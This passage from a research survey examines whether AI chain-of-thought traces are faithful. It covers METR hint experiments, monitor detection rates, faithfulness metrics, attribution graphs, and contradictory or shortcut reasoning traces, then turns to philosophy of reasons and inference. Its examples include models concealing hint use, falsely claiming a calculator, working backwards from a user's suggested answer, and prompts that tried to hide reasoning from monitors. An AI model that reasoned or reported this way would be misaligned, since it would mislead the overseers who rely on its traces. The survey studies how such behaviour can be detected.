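Chen and colleagues' hints were so simple that a model could use them without writing anything. METR argued that this made the hints a poor stand-in for the behaviour that safety researchers worry about most, such as planning sabotage, which probably requires written steps. It therefore wrote hints that a model had to work out. One was a fake software update note that gave the answer as the number of characters in a Latin phrase plus 4,002. The phrase has 54, so the answer was 4,056.

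In one experiment, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3 235B attempted maths problems with whole-number answers, which are hard to guess. Each model received only problems it had failed in ten attempts without a hint. A correct answer after a hint was therefore almost certainly due to the hint.

METR judged the traces by two standards. The strict one required a trace to mention the hint. The relaxed one also accepted a trace that showed every major step in working out the hint. For the hint "answer is 7 + 8 * 2", a trace that attributed the instruction to multiply 8 by 2 to a dream, then added 7 and answered 23, would fail the strict standard because the source is made up, but pass the relaxed one because the calculation is there. A trace that attributed 23 to divine inspiration would fail both.

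The models often failed the strict standard even with complex hints, but they almost never failed the relaxed one. METR examined 21,272 runs with hints that the models couldn't use without written steps, and found only three that plausibly failed the relaxed standard. Prompts designed to make the models hide what they were doing didn't change this. One prompt instructed the model to talk like a caveman and draw its answers from trees and stars. The resulting trace presented 92 as a count of stars, but it also contained the calculation that produced the number.

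METR also gave OpenAI's o3 the problem, the trace and the final output, but not the hint, and had it judge whether a model had used the hint. It correctly identified 99.3% of the runs that had used the hint and 96.2% of those that hadn't. It was almost as accurate when the hint was simple and the trace often didn't mention it.

The test probably made detection easier than it would be in practice. The runs with hints all used problems the model couldn't solve, and the runs without hints all used problems it could, so signs of a failed attempt may have been enough to tell them apart. METR also had to tell the models firmly to use the hints, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet otherwise ignored many of them more than 85% of the time. Even this accuracy produces many false alarms if hint use is rare. If 100 runs in 10,000 used a hint, o3 would flag about 99 of them, along with 376 runs that didn't use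 one.

Successful detection doesn't prove that the trace helped. One case study in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used hints from authority figures. A monitor correctly distinguished the answers that had changed from those that hadn't, but a simple rule based on the final answer alone did equally well.

METR's result applies mainly to influences that a model has to work through in writing. METR accepts that a trace may show no sign of simpler influences, such as a job applicant's ethnicity affecting how a model rates a résumé. Models can therefore mention simple hints only 25% of the time and still show almost all of their working when a hint is hard to use.

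### Testing the metrics

In *Faithfulness metrics don't measure faithfulness* (2026), Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested whether faithfulness scores identify faithful traces, using BonaFide, a benchmark built so that the correct labels are known. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) describes 1,016 traces from the part of BonaFide that uses misleading hints, written by ten models whose answers had followed the hint. The benchmark labels 889 of these traces unfaithful, so a detector that called every trace unfaithful would be right 87.5% of the time.

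A fairer measure is how often the metric gives a randomly chosen faithful trace a better score than a randomly chosen unfaithful one. Guessing would achieve 50%. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) reports that Gur-Arieh and colleagues found several metrics based on altering the trace or the prompt did worse than that. The paper also reports that a related metric scored 34.9% when compared with human labels, which is also worse than guessing.

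The paper's explanation is plausible. Like the test with inserted mistakes, the metric penalises a model for recovering its answer after an edit, even though a model that has really solved the problem can often do so. A rationalisation tied closely to one answer may no longer lead to that answer when part of it is missing, so it scores better.

Language models that read the trace may do better. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) compares eleven methods on expert-labelled traces. On logic questions answered by Llama 3.1, the best model judge scored 77.7 out of 100 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. The best method that alters the trace or the answer options scored 52.6. But a judge that reads only the text can't detect an influence that left no sign in it.

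These failures mostly concern metrics that infer faithfulness from whether an answer changes after an edit. The hint test has an advantage because the researchers know which influence they planted, but it checks for only that one.

### Using explanations to predict behaviour

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) argues that hint tests become less useful as models stop following hints. It quotes Anthropic's statement, in the documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, that the company lacked "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". But some models do follow hints. The 12 models Young tested switched to a wrong hinted answer in 20–45% of runs.

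Their alternative tests whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. Suppose a model decides that a patient doesn't have heart disease and gives the patient's age as the reason. An observer should then expect age to affect its decision about another patient. Five language models acted as observers and made each prediction with and without the explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

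normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Normalised gain is the share of the possible improvement in accuracy that explanations achieve. If they raise accuracy from 70% to 79%, the gain is 9/30, or 30%. The researchers tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases about subjects such as health, income and moral dilemmas, and found gains from 11.0% to 36.5%. They reached the same conclusion when they used reasoning traces instead of the explanations written for users.

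A model's own explanations also helped more than those from other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. That suggests the explanations contained some information specific to the model. But the measure doesn't test whether the explanation caused the answer, since an accurate account written afterwards would score just as well. Mayne and colleagues say they deliberately study description separately from causation.

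Explanations misled all five observers in 7.7% of cases for GPT-5.2 and 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course and killing four men or swerving and killing four women. It stayed on course and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. The explanation hadn't mentioned gender, and the stated principle implied staying on course both times. The researchers sampled only one answer per case, so GPT-5.2 might have switched by chance, but Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same dilemma.

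## Faithful and unfaithful traces compared

Rates of disclosure and reliance summarise many traces, but individual traces can fail in different ways. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) offer a checklist for telling these failures apart. They argue that a trace alone isn't enough to explain a model's answer, though many researchers treat it as sufficient. They estimate that 217 of 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought built a method or a safety argument that would fail if the traces were unfaithful.

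The checklist has four requirements: causal relevance, causal dependence, completeness and soundness. In one example, a model finds the perimeter of a right-angled triangle whose shorter sides are 5 cm and 12 cm. Its trace works out that the longest side is 13 cm, adds the three sides and gives the answer as 30 cm.

Causal relevance means that each step makes a difference to the answer. If the model still answers 30 after someone replaces a step with its opposite, either that step was irrelevant or the model corrected the change. Causal dependence means that the answer comes only from the steps. Suppose the prompt contains the false hint "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm", and the model copies 32 into its last step without mentioning the hint. The answer then comes from the hint, however sensible the earlier steps look.

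A trace is complete if it includes every factor critical to the answer, but it need not include every internal operation. It is sound if its steps meet the usual standards of good reasoning, such as logic or, in a legal case, the law.

Relevance and dependence are both kinds of reliance, and completeness is a demanding form of disclosure. Soundness is different because a trace that accurately records bad reasoning is still faithful to it. Barez and colleagues originally defined a faithful trace as both procedurally correct and true to the model's decision process. They now write that soundness isn't strictly required but still call all four requirements jointly necessary. Judging soundness separately from faithfulness avoids this contradiction.

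### Tracing features inside a model

The most direct way to check a trace is to compare it with the computation behind it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tried this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial Anthropic model.

A neuron in such a network tends to respond to many unrelated things, so a list of active neurons is hard to interpret. The researchers therefore trained a substitute for part of the model, built from 30 million features, which are units that are active only occasionally and often correspond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas. They labelled features by reading the passages that activated them. For each prompt, they calculated how strongly the active features influenced one another and the next token, dropped the weak connections and grouped similar features by hand. They call the resulting diagram an attribution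 graph.

When the model completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", the graph ran from Dallas to Texas, and from Texas and "capital" to Austin. The graph describes the substitute model and is only a hypothesis about the original, so the researchers tested it there. When they suppressed the original model's Texas features and activated California ones, it answered "Sacramento".

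The method misses a lot. Lindsey and colleagues found the graphs satisfying for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples are the successes. The substitute model reproduces the original imperfectly, and the graphs don't explain why the model attended to one part of the text rather than another. The work was also slow, though other researchers have since automated much of it. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had a language model group the features, and its groups included the intermediate step in 97 of 100 questions like the one about Dallas. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automated the whole process of describing a graph.

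### One square root and two cosines

Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs to examine three traces. In one, the problem required the square root of 0.64. The graph indicated that the model got its answer by computing the square root of 64, so the written step matched the internal one.

Another problem required the cosine of 23,423, which the model can't work out directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, but it didn't have one. The graph showed no sign of a real calculation, and the researchers concluded that the model was probably guessing, though they couldn't rule out a calculation that the graph had missed. For example, the model might have favoured values near 1 or −1 because cosines fall there more often.

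In the remaining trace, the model had to multiply the same cosine by 5, and the user claimed to have got 4 by hand. The model gave the cosine as 0.8, which makes the product exactly 4. According to the graph, it worked backwards to 0.8 from the user's 4 and the coming multiplication by 5. If the angle is in radians, the cosine is about 0.755 and the product about 3.78. A news article, *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, describes the model's answers to both cosine problems as incorrect.

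The researchers tested in two ways whether the model was working backwards. When they suppressed the features for 4, 5 or dividing by 5, the model's response moved away from 0.8. They also changed the user's suggested answer. In the cosine problem, the model's steps consistently led to the new suggestion, but in the square-root problem the model always found the right answer, despite some second-guessing.

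Changing the suggestion would have shown that the model was working backwards, without a graph or any other access to the model's internals. Knowing that the model had no calculator is also enough to reject its claim that it used one. The graphs are most useful for finding out what the model did instead.

Barez and colleagues say the backwards trace most closely fits a failure of relevance, dependence and completeness. It clearly fails completeness, because the text presents 0.8 as a cosine when it came from the user's 4. The other two failures are less certain. The graph shows why the model wrote 0.8, but not what it did with the number. The model may have multiplied 0.8 by 5 and got 4. If so, the answer did rely on a written step, and only the stated origin of that step was false. Editing the 0.8 in the text would test this.

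Sometimes a false account is hard to detect without looking inside the model. Asked for 36 + 59 in one word, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 95. Asked how it got there, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens. The attribution graph instead contained two parallel calculations, one estimating the sum at about 92 and the other finding its last digit, 5. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to do addition separately.

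The explanation came after the answer, so it wasn't a chain of thought and couldn't have helped produce the 95. Barez and colleagues group it with accounts that leave things out but aren't false. That seems too generous, since the model doesn't appear to have carried a 1.

### The same answer to opposite questions

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unfaithful traces without planting hints or editing steps. They asked models to compare two things, such as whether X is longer than Y, then asked in a separate conversation whether Y is longer than X. Both can't be true, so a model that answers Yes to both questions contradicts itself.

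Gemini 1.5 Pro contradicted itself when comparing the lengths of two novels. When asked whether *The Great Hunt* is longer than *House of Leaves*, it usually put *The Great Hunt* at over 800 pages and *House of Leaves* at about 700, and answered Yes. When asked whether *House of Leaves* is longer, it kept *House of Leaves* at about 700 pages but lowered *The Great Hunt* to about 600, and again answered Yes. Each trace compares its two page counts correctly, so a reader can see the contradiction only by reading both traces.

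The researchers tested 4,834 pairs of questions on subjects such as release dates, ages and the positions of cities. Each model answered every question ten times. They counted a pair as unfaithful if it met all of these conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points. This means that at least 15 of its 20 answers were the same.
- Across all questions of that type, the model's answers leaned towards Yes or No by at least five percentage points from an even split.
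- The model did worse on the question for which that leaning favoured the wrong answer.

| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no thinking | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up to 64,000 tokens of thinking | 0.25% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up to 1,024 tokens of thinking | 0.04% |

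These are shares of question pairs, so the top figure doesn't mean that 13% of GPT-4o-mini's traces were unfaithful. The lowest figures are also hard to interpret. Claude's 0.04% represents only two pairs, and with such a small thinking allowance, the model failed at least once to give a clear Yes or No on 27.1% of the questions. The larger allowance reduced this to 6.5%, but the model sometimes made up facts to answer.

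Ambiguous questions are another possible cause of contradictions. Arcuschin and colleagues estimate that about 2% of the pairs, or nearly 100, were still ambiguous after filtering. That is more than DeepSeek-R1's 18 unfaithful pairs, but ambiguity can't explain the much higher rate for GPT-4o-mini.

The cause of a contradiction is also unclear. The order of the question might affect which page count Gemini retrieves, and the model might then reason faithfully from that number. The researchers accept that they haven't ruled this out, but some of their evidence suggests it isn't the full explanation. Among models with enough unfaithful pairs to analyse, a typical model changed its argument but not its facts in 18% of those pairs. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for instance, answered No both when asked whether a river in India is south of a salt flat in Argentina and when asked the reverse. It compared latitudes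 for the first question, but for the second it often objected that places on different continents can't be compared this way.

In another case, Claude 3.7 Sonnet apparently had no date to recall for the film *Puratchikkaaran*, since it said it didn't know when asked directly with thinking off. With thinking on, it almost always answered Yes both when asked whether the film *Taal* came out later than *Puratchikkaaran* and when asked the reverse. It correctly dated *Taal* to 1999 but placed *Puratchikkaaran* before or after that year, whichever supported a Yes. It expressed some uncertainty about the dates in about a third of its traces but in none of its final replies.

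The researchers also trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B's internal vectors from before it began to answer. The best probe predicted about two thirds of the variation in how strongly the model leaned towards Yes on different types of question. The leaning was therefore partly detectable in advance, though this doesn't prove that the leaning determined the answers.

### Disguised shortcuts in hard mathematics

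Arcuschin and colleagues also examined solutions to 215 problems from the Putnam competition, a very difficult exam for university students. They chose problems whose answers are hard to guess and kept only solutions with the right final answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then answered eight yes-or-no questions about each important step, including whether it made an obviously invalid deduction and whether the model that wrote the solution ever acknowledged this. The researchers reviewed the flagged solutions themselves.

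They confirmed such shortcuts in 13 of the 69 correct solutions Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced with thinking turned off (18.8%) and 5 of the 114 it produced with thinking turned on (4.4%). For DeepSeek-R1, they confirmed shortcuts in 2 of 172 correct solutions (1.2%).

One problem asks for which positive whole numbers n the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers. Claude, without thinking, found that n = 1 works. It tried one set of numbers for n = 2, which failed, then wrote that "careful examination of the constraints" had ruled out every n from 2 upwards. The answer, n = 1, is correct, but the trace contains no such examination. A careful reader can spot this shortcut from the trace alone, unlike the contradictory page counts.

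In another problem, the task is to sum 2ᵃ/(3ᵇ5ᶜ) over all triangles with whole-number sides a, b and c. Claude's solution treats 2 + 4 + 8 + … as equal to −2, although the sum grows without limit, and still reaches the correct answer, 17/21. Arcuschin and colleagues count this as an unfaithful shortcut, but the invalid step could be how Claude actually got the answer.

With the false value, the sum over all combinations of a, b and c is −2 × 1/2 × 1/4 = −1/4. To get the sum for triangles, one subtracts the combinations in which one side is at least as long as the other two together. The same false rule gives −4/3 for those where a is too long, 3/14 for b and 5/84 for c. The result is:

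−1/4 + 4/3 − 3/14 − 5/84 = 17/21

The errors cancel exactly. If Claude calculated the answer this way, its trace was unsound but faithful.

The researchers also argue that the strongest models know when they are being illogical. In separate conversations, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking turned off flagged a step as clearly illogical in all 13 of its solutions with confirmed shortcuts. But it also flagged a step in 40 of its other 56 solutions, so this is weak evidence for the claim.

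### The cases against the checklist

| Case | What the text presents | What the evidence suggests | Test that helps most | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square root of 0.64 | A calculated root | The model computed it | Attribution graph | Faithful on this step |
| Cosine with "calculator" | A calculator result | Probably a guess | Checking which tools the model had | Incomplete and unsound |
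| Cosine with the user's answer | A calculated cosine | The model worked backwards from 4 | Changing the user's answer | Incomplete and unsound, dependence untested |
| 36 + 59 | Adding digits and carrying | An estimate combined with a last digit | Attribution graph | Sound, but a false account |
| Two novels | A comparison of page counts | A leaning towards Yes affected the answers | Reversing the question | Probably incomplete, dependence uncertain |
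| 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ | A careful examination | One failed trial and a leap | Close reading | Unsound, with a false description of the work |
| Sum over triangles | An impossible value for a series | Errors that could cancel | Redoing the algebra, then editing the −2 | Unsound, possibly faithful |

No single test would have sorted all of these traces correctly. A careful reader would notice the leap in the equation problem but accept the account of 36 + 59. A check for logical errors would reject the triangle sum even if the model had calculated it exactly as written.

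### Correct answers and faithful traces

A faithful trace can lead to a wrong answer. In the box puzzles, large models carried an altered arrangement through to a wrong result, which shows that they relied on what was written. The triangle with sides of 5 and 12 cm can illustrate this, and also how an unfaithful trace can lead to a right answer. Suppose a model miscalculates the longest side as 16 cm. If it then adds 5, 12 and 16 and answers 33, the answer is wrong, but the trace may accurately record how the model reached it. If it instead adds 5, 12 and 13 and answers 30, the answer is right, but the model has corrected its error without mentioning it, which Barez and colleagues call silent error correction.

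Even a correct answer with flawless steps can be unfaithful. Here is an invented example. Two models have to work out when a train arrives if it leaves at 14:50 and takes 95 minutes. Both write exactly the same thing:

> 95 minutes is 1 hour 35 minutes. One hour after 14:50 is 15:50. Another 35 minutes makes it 16:25.

Model A uses each result to get the next. Model B works out 16:25 straight from the question and writes the steps without using them. Nobody could tell the two models apart by reading their traces. But if someone changes 15:50 to 15:40 in both traces, Model A answers 16:15 and Model B still answers 16:25.

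Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, produced both kinds of behaviour in very small transformers. The models learned arithmetic that wraps around at 97, much as hours wrap around on a clock, so that −1 becomes 96. A typical line is:

2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96

A model can write this line whether it gets 96 from the middle step or directly from the question. If a researcher changes the 18 to 30, a model that uses the middle step answers 11, while one that skips it still answers 96.

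Wang and colleagues replaced some of the numbers in the middle steps of the training data with random ones. When they replaced only a few, the models learned to use the middle step. Above a certain level of errors, the models still wrote out the step but learned not to use it to get the answer. With no errors, the models could have predicted the training data perfectly with or without using the written step, but they learned to use it. Wang and colleagues think this is because getting the answer takes one operation from the middle step and two from the question.

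## What deliberation and control by reasons require

Changing a step in a trace can show that the step helped to cause the answer, but one thought can cause another without being a reason for it. A man thinking about his dentist's appointment may remember that he left the oven on. The first thought triggers the second, but he doesn't infer that the oven is on from the fact that he has an appointment. Philosophers disagree about what is required besides causation, and some set much stricter conditions than others.

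### Reasons and causes

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes three kinds of reasons. A normative reason favours an action. A motivating reason is the consideration for which someone acts. An explanatory reason explains why they acted, whether or not they had it in mind. Othello kills Desdemona because he wrongly believes she has been unfaithful. Her supposed infidelity is his motivating reason and his belief in it explains the killing, but he has no normative reason to kill her.

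The same consideration can play more than one of these roles. If a sugar tax would reduce child obesity, that fact favours the tax and may also be a finance minister's reason for introducing it. A corrupt minister might introduce the same tax to help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. She could still correctly say that it would reduce child obesity, but that wouldn't be her reason for introducing it.

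The distinction applies to conclusions too. In the hint tests, a professor's opinion that the answer is B is some evidence for B, so it can both cause the model to switch to B and be a weak reason for switching. A general leaning towards Yes can also cause an answer without being a reason for it.

In 1963 Donald Davidson argued that the reason for which someone acts must be a cause of the action. Suppose a woman has two reasons to vacuum early in the morning: she won't have time later, and the noise will annoy an inconsiderate neighbour. She may know both and act on only one. Davidson thought the reason she acted on was the one that caused her to vacuum.

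Causation isn't enough, though, as Davidson later showed with the example of a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and realises that letting go would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire and belief caused him to let go, but he didn't let go for that reason. A reason has to cause the action in the right way, and philosophers still disagree about what that way is.

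Deliberation also includes reasons that are outweighed. The woman may have a second, considerate neighbour whom the noise will disturb. If she gives this disturbance some weight but vacuums anyway, it has guided her thinking even though it isn't a reason for which she acted.

### A process that responds to reasons

The most influential account of control by reasons comes from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's book *Responsibility and Control* (1998). In the chapter "Moral Responsibility for Actions", they ask what kind of control makes someone morally responsible for an action. A traditional answer is that the person must have been able to do something else.

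An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows why they reject that answer. Frank Zappa is playing the banjo. He would happily switch to the guitar if Jimi Hendrix asked him to, except that Jerry Garcia, a benevolent demon in this example, is secretly ready to make him keep playing the banjo. Hendrix never asks, so Garcia never intervenes. Zappa couldn't have done anything but play the banjo, yet he played it for his own reasons.

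Fischer and Ravizza therefore look for control in the process that actually produced the action, which they call the mechanism. To test whether it responds to reasons, they ask what the same process would have done, without Garcia, if Hendrix had made his request. This kind of control, which they call guidance control, requires a mechanism that is the agent's own and is moderately responsive to reasons.

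Todd and Tognazzini (2008), in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, set out two conditions for control by reasons. The first, regular receptivity, requires a range of possible situations in which the same kind of mechanism operates and the agent has sufficient reason to do otherwise and recognises it. These situations must form an understandable pattern, and some of the reasons must be moral. The second, weak reactivity, requires only one possible situation in which the agent recognises a sufficient reason to do otherwise and does otherwise for that reason.

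The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* illustrates the difference with Matilda, who is waltzing at a dance and enjoying herself immensely. She needs money, so she would stop if someone offered her $1,000.

| Changed circumstance | Does she see sufficient reason to stop? | Does she stop? | What it suggests about the process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone offers her $100 | No | No | Little, since the offer is too small to matter to her |
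| Someone offers her $1,000 | Yes | Yes | It is receptive and reactive here |
| Someone offers her $2,000 | Yes | Yes | Its responses form an understandable pattern |
| Her mother is badly hurt and needs her | Yes | No | It is receptive but not reactive here |

Matilda still has a moderately responsive mechanism, despite how she treats her mother. She wouldn't have one if she would stop for exactly $1,000 but not for $1,001 or any other sum, because her one sensible response would then look like an accident.

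A stricter standard would require Matilda to stop whenever she had sufficient reason to. Fischer and Ravizza reject this because it would mean that anyone who knowingly does wrong lacks control and so can't be blamed. A looser standard would require her to respond in only one situation, so the Matilda who stops for exactly $1,000 would pass. Their moderate standard requires more of her in recognising reasons than in acting on them.

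Fischer and Ravizza defend this leniency by saying that a mechanism that can react to one reason to do otherwise can react to any. This is hard to believe of some addicts. They describe a man who gives up a drug only when he has a very strong reason, and say that a different mechanism is then at work because the reason gives him more energy and focus. Michael McKenna objected that it could just as well be the same mechanism, one that reacts only to strong reasons. Fischer and Ravizza rely on intuition to decide when two mechanisms are the same, and the verdict in this case depends on that intuition.

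Todd and Tognazzini find a gap in Fischer and Ravizza's receptivity requirement. Their character Tony recognises everyone's pain as a reason not to slap them, except yours, and he slaps you to amuse a friend. His mechanism responds to a wide and mostly sensible range of reasons, so he seems to have guidance control, but he couldn't have recognised your pain as a reason not to slap you. If Fischer and Ravizza reply that Tony's pattern of recognising reasons isn't understandable, they also have to excuse him for slapping Jessica, whose pain he does recognise. One repair is to require that the agent be able to recognise the reason actually present. Showing that a system responds well to many other reasons would then not establish that it has control in the case at hand.

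The account needs some adapting before it can apply to conclusions. A process that solves equations can be under the control of mathematical reasons without recognising moral ones. Reasons-responsive control is also not the same as deliberation. A driver who brakes for a child but would not have braked for a paper bag has responded to a reason without weighing anything.

### Making the process one's own

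Fischer and Ravizza don't think a person would be responsible for what a mechanism in their head did if someone else had installed it the night before, even if it responded perfectly to reasons. In the chapter *Taking Responsibility*, they argue that a mechanism becomes someone's own through a process in that person's past. Ownership is like a banknote's genuineness, which depends on where the note came from as well as what it looks like.

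Fischer (2006) writes in *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)* that as people grow up and receive a moral education, they come to believe that their choices make a difference to the world and that others can fairly praise or blame them for those choices. Fischer and Ravizza add that people must come to these beliefs in an appropriate way, which rules out brainwashing.

Ownership is the most contested part of the account, and the part that depends most on how an agent sees itself. Derk Pereboom argues that a sufficiently thorough manipulator could also produce the process of taking responsibility, so having the right history might not rule out manipulation. Andrew Eshleman points out that people could escape responsibility simply by never seeing themselves as responsible, even though that refusal may be part of what they are guilty of.

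### Taking the premises to support the conclusion

Paul Boghossian's *What is Inference?* (2014) sets a requirement for drawing a conclusion, the Taking Condition, which Hlobil quotes in *Against Boghossian, Wright and Broome on inference* (2014). Suppose a woman believes that the museum closes on Mondays and that today is Monday, and concludes that it is closed today. To meet the condition, she must take the premises to support the conclusion and draw the conclusion "because of that fact". The man who remembered his oven does neither.

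The condition looks modest, but it is hard to say what "taking" is. The obvious suggestion is a belief, which gives the woman three premises:

1. The museum closes on Mondays.
2. Today is Monday.
3. If 1 and 2 are true, the museum is closed today.

To infer anything from these three, she must also take them to support the conclusion. That requires a fourth belief, that if 1, 2 and 3 are true, the museum is closed today. The fourth requires a fifth, and so on, so she never reaches the conclusion. In Lewis Carroll's 1895 version of this story, a tortoise accepts every premise Achilles writes down but still won't accept the conclusion.

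Boghossian knew about the problem and suggested that taking consists in following a rule. But working out what a general rule requires in a particular case seems to need another inference, so the regress may return. Boghossian doubts that moving the rule-following to processes below the level of the person would help. Wright (2012) agrees that it can't help if we keep the Taking Condition, and concludes that we should drop the condition.

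*Inference Without the Taking Condition* defends a similar view, on which the woman treats her premises as supporting her conclusion only in the trivial sense that she infers it from them. She needn't represent the support. Hlobil also rejects the condition but keeps one motivation for it. It would be very odd for the woman to say, "It's Monday, so the museum is closed, but that's a bad inference," and Hlobil thinks any account of inference has to explain why this sounds so much like a contradiction.

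### Reasoning without awareness

Boghossian limits his account to reasoning that is conscious and voluntary. In *Who is a Reasoner?*, the philosopher Yair Levy argues that this leaves out too much. In one experiment, 14-month-old infants watched an adult switch on a light panel with her head. They were much more likely to copy her when her hands had been free than when they had been occupied. The infants seem to have reasoned that she would have used her hands if that had worked, though they could hardly have spelled this out to themselves.

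Levy also borrows an example from Susanna Siegel about a diner who suddenly loses interest in a pepperoni pizza. The diner is responding to its saltiness, its greasy look, a disliked acquaintance who loves pepperoni and some moral arguments against meat, without consciously thinking about any of them. If these things changed, the aversion would weaken. Unlike a headache, the diner's conclusion that the pizza is "yucky" can also be more or less justified.

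On Levy's account, a reasoner is someone whose thinking others can represent as if it were conscious and explicit, but the representation must be more than a convenient description. In one of Levy's examples, children say that the local tractors, which climb better in reverse, are afraid of steep hills. This description predicts how the tractors move, but it isn't true of how they work. Levy therefore requires a real mental transition in which the conclusion responds to the premises, as part of an attempt to settle a question. The account depends mostly on these requirements, but Levy only sketches what responding to premises involves.

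The sketch yields a useful test of whether someone is reasoning, which is whether discovering that their argument is fallacious would make a difference to them. Someone who uses a fallacious argument without noticing may still be reasoning, only badly, while someone who knows it is fallacious and doesn't care is probably not reasoning at all.

Levy treats deliberation as a special kind of reasoning that is typically conscious, explicit, drawn out and open-ended. "Typically" allows for exceptions, but showing that infants can infer something without awareness doesn't show that anyone can weigh up a career change without being aware of it.

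Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, find the same division in debates about AI. Demanding accounts of reasoning require a subject who holds beliefs and appreciates how one supports another. They consider the case for reasoning in language models tenuous by those standards. On less demanding accounts, whether a model reasons depends on the kind of computation it performs. For example, completing "Curiosity killed the" with "cat" depends on that particular phrase, while a rule such as "if p then q; p; therefore q" works whatever p and q are about.

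Millière and Buckner describe a transformer that learned to follow chains of variable assignments in short programs, using a mechanism that worked regardless of the variables involved. They think such results suggest that language models can, at least in principle, meet the computational standard. Even if a model met that standard, it might not take anything to be a reason.

### Commitment and answerability

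Some philosophers think that reasoning or acting in the full sense also means taking a position and answering for it. Robert Brandom, in *Making It Explicit* (1994), treats assertion as a move in a practice of giving and asking for reasons. Someone who says that a ball is red also commits to what follows from that, for example that it is coloured. Others may ask what entitles the speaker to the claim, and a speaker who can't answer should withdraw it. A parrot that squawks "red" whenever it sees something red responds reliably but doesn't make any such commitment.

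On Michael Bratman's view, agents govern themselves through lasting policies about which considerations should count in their decisions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a policy of working hard after dinner restricts a person's other plans and helps connect one day to the next. Bratman thinks this continuity is why such a policy, unlike a passing desire, can represent the person's own standpoint.

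In *What Happens When Someone Acts?* (1992), J. David Velleman asks what part agents themselves play in their actions. He imagines meeting an old friend to settle a minor disagreement, but the conversation turns into a quarrel and they part in anger. Looking back, he realises that old grievances had produced a decision to end the friendship, and that this decision had prompted his hurtful remarks. His desires had caused the decision and the decision had caused his behaviour, but he himself seems to have taken no part in either. Velleman's solution is a further motive, the desire to act in accordance with reasons, which adds its force to whichever reasons seem strongest.

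Brandom's demand concerns a person's standing with others, Bratman's concerns the person's own future, and Velleman's concerns the motives at work in a single action. A mere disposition to produce the right behaviour meets none of these demands. In *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, Fleig-Goldstein (2026) uses Akeel Bilgrami's work to explain why. People can be committed to doing more about climate change and still fail to do it, provided they accept criticism and are prepared to do better. Someone may also be disposed to scroll through social media all evening without being committed to it.

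Deliberation probably doesn't always require ownership. A barrister can weigh the arguments for a client's position without adopting it, and a mathematician can reason from an assumption in order to refute it. But someone who weighs the arguments for moving to another city, decides to go and then treats the decision as having nothing to do with them has deliberated incompletely.

### Weaker and stronger notions

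| Notion | What it requires | What it doesn't require | Is consciousness part of it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid step-by-step problem solving | Each step follows from earlier ones, and the result depends on the steps | Recognising anything as a reason | No |
| Reasons-responsive control | The process recognises reasons in an understandable pattern and can act on them | Explicit weighing, or valid steps every time | Not as a stated condition, though most examples involve conscious people |
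| Owned deliberation | The agent weighs considerations for and against, settles the matter on that basis and is prepared to defend or withdraw the conclusion | Valid reasoning, or a complete knowledge of one's own motives | Disputed |

Fischer and Ravizza include both responsiveness and ownership in guidance control. The table separates them because a system might recognise and act on a wide range of reasons without seeing itself as responsible. Joseph Keshet's argument about reasoning models draws on both conditions.

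The first notion doesn't imply the second. A long-division program follows valid steps, and changing an intermediate digit changes the result. But if the user has entered the wrong bill, the program can't recognise that as a reason to stop. The third notion also doesn't include the first, since people often deliberate with bad arguments. An invalid step in a trace is evidence of poor problem solving, but weaker evidence of whether the system was responding to reasons.

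Whether the third notion requires consciousness is disputed because its parts come from different theories. Boghossian's account is by definition about conscious reasoning, while Brandom's commitments depend on what someone is answerable for rather than on what they experience. Even on the more permissive theories, writing phrases such as "on the other hand" falls far short of weighing considerations and standing by the result.

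### How well people know their own reasons

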